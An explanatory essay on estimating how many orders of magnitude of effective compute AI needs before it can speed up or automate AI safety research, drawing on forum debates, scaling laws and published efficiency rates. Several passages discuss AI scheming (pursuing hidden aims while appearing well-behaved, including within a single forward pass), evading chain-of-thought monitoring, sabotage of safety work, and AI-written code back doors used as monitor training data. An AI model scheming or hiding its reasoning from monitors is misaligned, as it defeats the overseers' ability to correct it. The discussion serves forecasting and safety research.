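# How much more effective compute AI needs before it can automate AI safety research: how to estimate it

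## The question and the terms it uses

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them, and how to limit the harm when they do. AI may eventually do much of this work itself. How soon depends partly on how much more computing power developers must use for training and how much better their methods must get. Forecasters can combine the two in a single figure, effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. They measure the increase still needed in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

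One such forecast comes from a 2024 comment by Bogdan Ionut Cirstea on the online forum LessWrong. After saying that he was quite uncertain, Cirstea wrote that he had "short timelines", meaning that he expected AI able to do most research work to arrive within a few years. He thought it likely that "not many more OOMs [orders of magnitude] of effective compute will be needed" for something that could "30x AI safety research", "as long as we really try". He also expected shorter timelines and smaller gaps to come with "fewer architectural changes, all else equal".

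With a 30-fold speedup, a year's worth of results would arrive in about twelve days. "Not many" could mean two OOMs or five, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Anyone checking the remark must first say what should go 30 times faster, then put a number on "not many".

### The exchange behind the claim

The discussion began on 5 March 2024 with *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), which challenged the fear of scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims and behaves well only so that its developers leave it alone. A common argument for expecting this is that more possible systems would scheme than would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner held that such counting gives practically no evidence. His conclusion covered systems pretrained to predict text and then lightly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements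 of a system's answers are used to adjust its behaviour. He left aside training meant to make a system autonomous.

One commenter under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* broadly agreed, though with a probability of scheming nearer 5% than 0.1%, and distinguished two versions of the question. The first is how likely scheming is by the time AI makes human workers obsolete, assuming this kind of training leads to such AI. The second is whether scheming or obsolescence comes first if developers keep scaling. The commenter found the second version much more confusing because either event might need an enormous scale. In a footnote, the commenter narrowed the target to AI that makes safety researchers obsolete, which requires less robotics and less contact with the physical world.

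Cirstea took up the second version with the narrower target and added scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around a model that splits a task into parts, gives the model tools or samples several answers, and does so in a form that people can read. His question was whether AI could replace safety researchers before it became dangerous in this particular way.

A sceptical commenter then asked whether the designs under discussion would become "very uncompetitive" long before any AI could replace safety researchers. The commenter referred to "realistic delay budgets", meaning the limited time a developer can lose to its rivals for the sake of a safer design. A design that falls too far behind drops out of use, however safe it is. Cirstea replied that "not many more OOMs" were needed. If the target is close, current designs have to stay competitive for only a short while, and a different architecture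 has less time to displace them.

The sceptic did see one possible plan: keep early powerful AI under control, use it to make a safer approach far more competitive, and have the next systems, built on that approach, do the remaining work. The drawback was that this might require a lot of general capabilities work, which others could then scale up in its most powerful and least safe form. Cirstea liked the plan and thought the real disagreement was about this drawback, because he was more optimistic that the plan could work without a huge amount of capabilities work.

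None of this is a measurement, and Cirstea did not present it as one. He suggested that the direct approach, a method based on scaling laws for text prediction, might give a rough upper bound on the effective compute needed. He would have preferred more empirical evidence from scaling curves on tests of automated safety research, which would show how performance rises with effective compute and where it reaches the target. He also wanted similar curves for abilities that scheming would require, such as chaining together several facts that a model learned in training and that do not appear in its prompt.

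Cirstea has said he works on automating safety research because he expects short timelines, has little hope for international coordination, and thinks the work suits him. This explains why the size of the gap matters to people in his position, but it isn't evidence of how large the gap is.

### Compute, efficiency and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A neural network consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them little by little until the network predicts its data well. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

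training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For example, training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance as an older one. If a new method gets there with a fifth of the operations, its efficiency is 5 relative to the old. Effective compute is the product:

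effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

So a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations with the newer method has an effective compute of 10²⁷. The unit is an operation spent the old way, and the figure means that someone using the old method would have needed 10²⁷ operations to match the result. (These numbers, too, are invented.)

In the thread under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the sceptical commenter guessed that reinforcement learning on programming was worth a factor of 2 to 3 in effective compute for the best models of early 2024, or 0.3 to 0.5 OOM. The commenter called this a wild guess from a few public facts, and it deserves no more trust than that. But it shows how to use the unit to express an improvement in training method as the extra compute that would have had the same effect.

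The guess came from a dispute in which "gap" had a narrower meaning. Cirstea had argued that imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what people write or do, would probably remain the most efficient source of new abilities until close to human level. The "gap" was the distance left for reinforcement learning to cover. The commenter raised AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which needed a massive amount of reinforcement learning to play somewhat worse than the best humans. Cirstea doubted the analogy because AlphaStar was a specialised system with an easily available reward signal and far less human data to imitate than a language model has, and even so it started from imitation. From here on, the effective-compute gap means the whole distance between today's best systems and a stated target, whichever kind of training covers it.

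A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to compute, parameters or data. A common form is

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the model's prediction error, C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. Take α = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. The next factor of ten cuts what remains by 11% again. Equal ratios of compute thus have equal proportional effects, wherever on the scale one starts, and this is the reason for counting in OOMs. Adding 10²⁵ operations is a large step for a small model and a negligible one for a model that has already used 10²⁷.

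The formula predicts a model's error on text. It doesn't directly predict how well the model does research, so any estimate that starts from a scaling law also needs an argument linking text error to research ability.

### Architecture, forward passes and chains of thought

Architecture is the structure of a network and of the computation it performs, as distinct from its training data, training method and size. The transformer, the architecture behind the best-known language models, lets the computation at each token draw on all the earlier tokens at once. Making a transformer ten times larger or giving it much more reinforcement learning does not change its architecture, however differently it behaves. A network that carried a hidden internal memory from step to step, in place of text that people can read, would have a different architecture. The distinction matters for the second half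 of Cirstea's claim because methods can change a great deal while the architecture stays the same, and a forecaster who confuses the two will count far too many architectural changes.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, which in a language model yields one token. The number of layers in a transformer limits how many reasoning steps it can take in sequence in one pass. A model gets around this limit by writing a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can spread a long argument over thousands of passes and leave a written record.

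Cirstea worried more about scheming inside one forward pass than about scheming in a chain of thought, because he thought the written record gave monitoring and control methods a better chance. He also expected single-pass scheming to come later, and he proposed to define "later" in terms of effective compute, so that an ability comes later if it needs more effective compute. The order mattered to him because he hoped AI could replace safety researchers at a lower level of effective compute than it would need to scheme without writing anything down. A written chain of thought helps only if it reflects the reasoning that produces the answer, and whether it does is a separate question.

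### From a gap to a date

Two formulas carry the whole estimate:

gap in OOMs = log10(required effective compute) − log10(current effective compute)

years = gap ÷ OOMs gained per year

Both effective-compute figures have to use the same reference method. The choice of method does not affect the gap, because changing it adds the same amount to both logarithms. The second formula assumes a steady rate of progress. If the rate changes, the date is when the OOMs gained since today add up to the gap.

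Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best system has an effective compute of 10²⁷ and the target needs 5 × 10²⁹. The logarithms are 27 and 29.7, so the gap is 2.7 OOMs, a factor of 500. Suppose also that each year developers use four times as much training compute and methods become three times as efficient. Together that is a factor of 12, or about 1.08 OOMs a year, so the target is 2.5 years away. If the requirement is ten times higher, the answer becomes 3.4 years. If instead progress runs at half the assumed number of OOMs a year, it becomes 5 years.

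The first formula can also give zero or a negative number, which means someone has already trained a system with enough effective compute. Any remaining obstacle is something else, perhaps scaffolding, access to computers for experiments, or lack of effort. Cirstea's proviso about really trying matters here because a field that puts all its effort into automation may need much less effective compute than one that waits for general-purpose products to improve.

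Most people want to know the date, but estimating the gap is also useful, partly because forecasters can agree on a date while disagreeing about the size of the gap and the rate of progress. Suppose one forecaster puts the target 4 OOMs away with progress at 2 OOMs a year, and another puts it 1 OOM away with progress at half an OOM a year. Both will predict two years. If a chip shortage then cuts progress to a quarter of an OOM a year, the first forecaster's estimate rises to 16 years and the second's to only 4. Budgets, chip supply and regulation all affect the rate, and a date alone gives no way to update the forecast when they change.

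The gap also makes the sceptical question about delay budgets quantitative. Suppose that a safer architecture needs ten times as much compute as its rival for the same performance. It is then one OOM behind, so at 1.08 OOMs of progress a year, a developer who chose it would be about eleven months behind. Whether that is tolerable depends on the developer and its competitors. We can also use effective compute to compare which capability comes first without predicting dates. If automated safety research needs less effective compute than single-pass scheming, it comes first at any speed of progress, provided that people use the systems for safety research as soon as they can.

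The estimate follows a fixed order. The first step is to define which safety research AI should speed up, and by how much. The next is to estimate the effective compute of today's systems and, using several methods that fail in different ways, the effective compute that the target requires. These figures are then checked against what AI systems have already done in safety research. The claim about architecture has to be judged separately, because a small gap makes it more plausible but doesn't prove it. The last steps are to combine the estimates, divide the gap by a rate of progress to get a range of dates, and write down in advance which observations would change that range.

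## Defining the target: how much faster, and which safety research

Cirstea's phrase "30x AI safety research" has at least four possible meanings, and AI would need different abilities for each. The mildest is that single tasks go faster, so that a researcher codes an experiment in one hour instead of thirty. A stronger meaning is that AI multiplies the labour force, so that a team does its own part of the work as if everyone in it worked thirty times faster. A third, harder still to achieve, is that the whole field gets results thirty times sooner, which also depends on computing power, waiting time, and people's judgement about what to try next. The fourth is full automation, which means that the work no longer needs people, at whatever speed it gets done.

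*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a usable definition of multiplied labour. AI accelerates labour Y times if it is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work Y times faster. The baseline is the AI tools that were public in January 2023. The company may spend as much on running its AI as on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to integrate the AI into its work.

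Greenblatt also guessed what such systems would be like, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was current. A 3x system would feel like a fairly junior engineer and handle tasks of about four hours. A 10x system would feel like a median engineer at a top AI company and handle two-day tasks. He thought more than 30x might come with AI that beats top experts at virtually all work a person can do remotely, including tasks longer than a year. He put question marks after the four-hour and two-day figures, so they deserve little weight. But on this view, AI that triples labour is far less capable than AI that multiplies it by thirty, and a forecaster who confuses the two will badly misjudge how much effective compute is needed.

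Greenblatt gives a test for full automation of AI research and development (R&D) in a footnote to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*. The work counts as fully automated if removing all but 5 or 10 people would slow progress by less than 5%, after a short time for adaptation. He keeps a few people because, with nobody left, some trivial component might halt everything.

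Ajeya Cotra uses a looser test on the blog Planned Obsolescence. It is met if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she calls pretty arbitrary. She also separates three milestones. At adequacy, AI makes at least some progress without people. At parity, losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. At supremacy, the work would go better without people. In 2026 she expected adequacy within a couple of years if it had not already arrived, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Under her forecast, choosing supremacy instead of adequacy as the target therefore moves the date by about three years.

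Both definitions concern AI R&D in general, but they apply easily to safety research. Neither measures speed. If AI did 97% of safety research instantly and people did the rest, results could arrive thirty times faster, but the research would still stop without those people.

### How much of the work AI has to take over

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from parallel processors, gives the share of work that AI must do. Take a result that used to cost one unit of working time. AI takes over a share p of that time and does it s times faster, while the rest goes at the old pace. The new time is (1 − p) + p/s, so

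speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Solving for p gives the share needed for a speed-up of S:

p = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

The table below gives worked figures for three targets. The last column uses Greenblatt's guess that AI researchers would run at about 50 times human speed around the point of full automation. His guess accounts for AIs never resting, thinking faster, coordinating better and switching to cheaper models for easy steps.

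| Speed-up | Share needed if AI's part takes no time | If AI is 100 times faster | If AI is 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 30 | 96.7% | 97.6% | 98.6% |

Going from a tenfold to a thirtyfold speed-up requires automating less than seven more percentage points of the work, but that work is likely to be the hardest to automate. At a thirtyfold speed-up, a 40-hour week of work has to be done in 80 minutes, including the time humans spend checking the AI's output. If the AI works at 100 times human speed, its share of the work takes 23 of those minutes.

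The share p has to be a share of time, because an AI that handles 97% of tasks may have done only the short ones. Published automation figures also tend to sound more impressive than the speed-ups they imply. As Chan, Winter and colleagues note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Anthropic says that AI completed 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision. If that were a share of time, the AI's part took no time and everything else went at the old pace, R&D would be 1.35 times as fast.

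### Labour and compute

Amdahl's law deals with working time only. Many experiments also need computers, and a simple formula for this is

output = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Here labour includes the work of people and AI, compute means computing power for experiments, and a, which is between 0 and 1, measures the importance of labour. If compute stays fixed, a speed-up of S requires S^(1/a) times as much labour. A thirtyfold speed-up therefore requires 900 times the labour if a = 0.5, and about 290 times if a = 0.6. Thirty times the labour at a = 0.5 makes the field only 5.5 times faster, so the two readings of Cirstea's remark give very different results.

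The value 0.5 has some support. Greenblatt has written that, at current margins, AI companies seem to get similar returns from more compute and from faster labour, and that the square root of the labour multiplier is a reasonable first guess at the effect of limited compute. But his estimate of total AI progress implies that labour has a larger effect. He assumed that software accounts for two-fifths of progress, and estimated that tripling labour would make total progress 1.6 times as fast and that a tenfold increase would make it 3.2 times as fast. This implies that software progress alone would be 2.5 and 6.5 times as fast. The square root would give 1.7 and 3.2, about half as much in the tenfold case.

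The required 900-fold increase in labour may be roughly what full automation would supply. According to Chan and colleagues, a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. It is unclear whether the developer would give safety research that much of its compute. Extra copies are also worth less than extra speed, because copies duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. With ten times as much compute for experiments, the required increase in labour would fall from 900-fold to 90-fold.

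Running the AI researchers also uses compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats inference compute, which runs finished models, separately from experimental compute, and either one can limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "effective compute" to mean the research input that hardware supplies at the current level of efficiency, rather than the effective compute of a training run.

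### Whether compute is a bottleneck

The formula with a = 0.5 has no ceiling: with enough labour, any speed is possible. Economists often use a more general version in which there can be one:

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, this formula becomes the square-root one above. When ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, adding labour can never raise output above 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level. The next table gives worked figures for the labour needed at fixed compute.

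| Speed-up | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times | 12 times | 22 times |
| 10 | 100 times | 810 times | impossible |
| 30 | 900 times | 2.7 billion times | impossible |

For a threefold speed-up the choice of ρ hardly matters, but for a thirtyfold one almost everything depends on it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily research labour and compute can replace each other, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 when ρ is 0, higher when the inputs replace each other easily, and 0 when more of one is useless without more of the other. Their plain model gave 2.58,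 which implies that labour could readily replace compute. They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest training runs, which grow more expensive every year. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

We can't tell from the data which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that in every year, every company spent a third as much on it as on training, which is the ratio a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the large-experiments model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

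Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he says they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same machines. He responds to the objection that only large experiments count by saying that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past ten years, even though the number of large experiments fell because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. He also thinks it implausible that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's, based on conversations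 with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help.

One commenter pressed Davidson further, arguing that compute for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years and human labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the commenter said, companies should by now be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute, and they aren't. Davidson accepted this as an objection to the plain formula but thought it was weaker against the version that counts large experiments. Another commenter pointed out that the relative price of compute and labour had also changed by orders of magnitude, and that any test has to account for prices, as Whitfill and Wu's does.

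The range from −0.2 to 0 matters for the target here, although Davidson treats it as a minor uncertainty in the early stages of an AI-driven acceleration. Nine hundred times the labour gives a thirtyfold speed-up at 0 but only about a tenfold one at −0.2. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, called the evidence on compute mixed and asked for more data. Until those data exist, we should be much less confident in a forecast of a thirtyfold research speed-up on fixed compute than in a forecast of a threefold one.

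### Differences between kinds of safety research

These estimates come from companies whose main business is making AI more capable, and safety research may depend less on compute. Safety research also includes very different kinds of work. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. In red teaming, people or other AI systems attack a model's safeguards to find failures before others do. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network. Conceptual work deals with questions that experiments often can't settle, such as what would count as evidence that a system is safe.

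Jan Wehner has made the most detailed forecast of which areas AI will speed up first. He scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation. The factors are the length of the tasks, how much of the work is routine engineering rather than insight, the available training data, the quality of feedback, how little the work depends on compute, the risk that scheming AI sabotages it, and companies' incentive to automate it. He gave feedback and compute the largest weights, 2.5 each out of a total of 8.6. The scores combine his own judgement, after about a week's work, with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

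| Area | Feedback | Freedom from compute limits | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (containing a model that may be hostile) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work too hard to check directly) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| *Agent scaffolding* | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
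| *Training efficiency* | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| *Data generation* | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| *Post-training methods* | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| *Pre-training algorithms* | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |

Capabilities areas are in italics. The averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. Wehner forecast that most capabilities areas would reach a tenfold speed-up before most safety areas, and he expected the same order for any speed-up between about 2-fold and 30-fold. Evaluations and control ranked as the safety areas most likely to gain early, and theory ranked last.

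The result in his table is fragile. Better feedback puts capabilities ahead by about 1.2 points, but safety's lighter dependence on compute offsets about 1.05 of that. The rest of capabilities' lead comes mostly from the scores for insight, sabotage and incentives. If the weight on compute were 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two averages would be equal. The dispute about compute therefore matters here too, because if large experiments are the bottleneck, capabilities research slows down more than safety research. In the labour-compute formula, a safety area with a = 0.8 (an invented value) would need only 70 times the labour for a thirtyfold speed-up, compared with 900 times for one with a = 0.5.

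One commenter thought the forecast relied too heavily on scheming, since AI systems may well not scheme, in which case safety research might keep pace. Wehner replied that he could drop that factor and reach the same conclusion, and the scores support this, since the lead shrinks from 1.24 to about 0.94 but doesn't disappear. The same commenter made a better point about evaluation. Once AI does week-long tasks well, testing whether a new version is an improvement also takes weeks, unless researchers find a faster proxy. This would slow much of capabilities research, though not work on efficiency or on pre-training, which already has a good proxy in text prediction. Short experiments would still answer many safety questions. The commenter admitted that the natural test of whether an AI is trustworthy, which is to give it enough power to take over and watch what it does, would take a very long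 time, but nobody would run that test anyway.

Ben West suggested that Wehner also ask where quantity can make up for quality. A thousand mediocre examples of an AI hiding a back door in code are useful to people who build monitors, but that many mediocre ideas for pre-training are nearly worthless. Wehner agreed, and thought this favoured control and evaluations.

Because the kinds of work differ so much, a single speed-up for the whole field depends on how one combines them. Suppose evaluations, red teaming, interpretability and conceptual work each take a quarter of researchers' time, and AI makes the first three 100 times faster and conceptual work twice as fast. If a finished result needs all four in those proportions, the field speeds up about 7.5 times. If any work counts as output, even endless evaluations, the average speed-up is about 75 times. If the goal is for AI to make safety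 researchers obsolete, the first calculation is the right one, and its result depends mostly on the slowest kind of work.

### Delays, and a target someone can check

A capable model takes time to speed up a field. Greenblatt has sketched what he calls quite an optimistic case, with one year of 3x AI followed by one year of 10x AI. He supposes that safety research loses half the benefit to integration delays, the overhead of working safely and the difficulty of accelerating this kind of work, which leaves about six additional years' worth of research. The halving is also a guess, but it is large compared with most of the other corrections. Chan and colleagues mention training runs of three months or more, and a safety study that has to follow such a run from start to finish will take at least as long.

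A target that someone could check has to fix the kinds of work, the baseline, the compute, the time for adaptation and the standard of quality. One version, for a thirtyfold speed-up, is this:

> After six months of working with an AI system, a safety research team of fixed size finishes a set of projects in one-thirtieth of the time that comparable teams without AI take on matched projects. Evaluations, red teaming, interpretability and conceptual work each make up a quarter of the set, measured in the comparison teams' hours. Each project starts from a question, so the time includes choosing the method. It also includes all human checking. Both groups have the same compute for experiments, and the team with AI may spend up to as much on running it as on salaries. Reviewers who do not know which group did the work judge the AI-assisted team's results to be at least as good as the comparison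 teams'.

With a thirtyfold speedup, projects that take the comparison teams three months would take three days. The easier targets are threefold and tenfold speedups. Full automation needs a separate trial to test whether the pace drops by less than 5% when all but 5 or 10 people leave. That would be hard to confirm. If project times typically vary by a factor of two either way, a conventional statistical comparison needs around 2,900 projects in each group to detect a 5% slowdown, compared with about 90 to detect Cotra's 25%.

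Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly capability benchmarks, may not show whether automation speeds up progress on capabilities more than on safety. Running the same trial on capabilities projects would answer that question for the teams involved and test Wehner's forecast.

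## Measuring effective compute and placing today's systems on the scale

The effective-compute gap is the distance between today's best systems and a target. Outsiders have to estimate where today's systems are, usually by starting from an older generation and adding the OOMs that developers have gained since then through larger training runs and better methods. Spring 2024 is a good starting point because Cirstea made his remark that year, so the gains since then can be subtracted from the distance he had in mind.

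### Training compute

If a developer publishes the number of parameters and tokens, the rule of thumb given earlier yields the training compute. Otherwise one can estimate it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. In large runs with published figures, it has mostly been between 30% and 55%. For example, a run on 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Getting the number of chips wrong by a factor of two would shift the result by only 0.3 OOM, so even rough knowledge of the hardware is useful.

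Developers have published neither kind of figure for the closed models of 2026, but their spending allows a cruder estimate of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and from spending data collected by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They say they had to guess about chips, utilisation and prices to convert dollars into operations. Their series also combines training with experiments, so it doesn't give the compute of any single model.

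Growth rates are easier to find. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models grew four to five times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. Growth has been uneven since then. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. Epoch AI estimated in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and performed about as well. Steady fivefold annual growth from 2024 to 2026 is therefore an assumption, and each year without growth would lower the total by 0.7 OOM. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow within a few years, perhaps by 2029, because investment or chip-making capacity would run short.

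### Algorithmic efficiency

To compare an old method with a new one, researchers train a series of models with each at increasing compute and pick a level of performance that both methods reach. The efficiency gain, which people in the industry call a compute multiplier, is the compute the old method needs to reach that level divided by the compute the new one needs.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran this comparison. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or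 about 15x over six years, rather than the 44x that comes from multiplying the two separate gains. A forecaster who multiplies gains from separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

At frontier scale such experiments would cost too much, so most published rates come from statistics on existing models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, judged by how well they predicted standard texts. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token of data worth more every year, at a constant exponential rate. As training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the doubling times combine like this:

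1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)

As an invented example, if parameters and data each became twice as effective every 16 months, better methods alone would double effective compute every 8 months. The fit also gave a doubling time of about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Doubling every 8 months is growth of 2.8x a year, usually rounded to 3x. After updating the data, Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval for this estimate, 1.5x to 64x a year.

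Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines results on many tests. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the method. To find k, they looked at families of models that Meta had trained with one recipe at several sizes. They then worked out how fast b had risen among the best models. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the rise in b over a year. With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, it is about 6x. But the result depends heavily on k. Two of the three families gave 5x and 4x, while the third gave 20x for reasons that Ho and his co-authors could not explain, and the full range runs from 1x to 50x. Whitfill and colleagues, who compared model families in a similar way, arrived at 3.5x.

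A simpler approach is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell by 16x to 60x a year.

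### Why the published rates differ

The estimates differ partly because of what they include. The 3x figure covers only pre-training, the initial training on text, and its data stop in 2023. It therefore excludes the reasoning models that followed, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. MIRI's figure includes this later training.

MIRI's figure also describes catching up to a level that someone else has already reached. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation), and the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers at the frontier usually have no stronger model to learn from, so catch-up rates may not apply to them. In the forum discussion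 of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one commenter thought the estimate was too high even for catching up, because developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data over time.

Fitting a line through a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute, which, taken literally, implies a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240-million-fold. More elaborate statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

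*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch AI's eight-month halving time with a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of 3x that other researchers inferred from prices. These are close, but their agreement is only weak evidence, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the 3x doesn't come from training runs. Anson Ho, who worked on both the 3x and the 6x estimates, has since given a personal best guess of 10x in Epoch AI's newsletter, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and said it might change from day to day.

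### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They trained small models, changing one component at a time, and added estimates from the literature for changes they couldn't test. Together, these changes accounted for a gain of less than 100x at small scale.

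They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, over a range of sizes. To reach an easy error level, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The removable part of the error fell in proportion to compute^(−0.067) for the LSTM and compute^(−0.093) for the transformer. Setting the two errors equal gives

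efficiency gain ∝ (transformer's compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ (transformer's compute)^0.39

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything. Their curves and other estimates, extended to the compute of 2023, give a total gain of 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

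The extension goes about five OOMs beyond the largest LSTM experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Whatever the exact total, a gain that depends on scale is a problem for effective compute as a unit, because the measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about 2x relative to ordinary transformers, which is a yearly gain of zero.

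The choice of reference method therefore cancels out of the gap only if efficiency gains are the same at every scale. With these exponents, a gap of 3 OOMs in transformer units becomes 4.2 OOMs in LSTM units. The current position, the requirement and the yearly rate must all use the same reference, which from here on is the methods of spring 2024. Most published rates don't use exactly that reference, so any count based on them is approximate.

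Growth in compute and efficiency may also slow together. If part of the efficiency gain comes from using the same methods at larger scale, that part stops when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such gains as weak evidence against extrapolating past efficiency growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume a similar link, but because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency.

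### OOMs gained since spring 2024

If compute grew fivefold a year over the two and a half years from spring 2024 to autumn 2026, larger training runs added 2.5 × log10(5) = 1.75 OOMs. The table adds the efficiency gain at each published rate. These calculations assume that each rate held throughout the period.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | OOMs from efficiency | Total OOMs |
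|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models) | 1.57x | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5x | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 1.9 | 3.7 |
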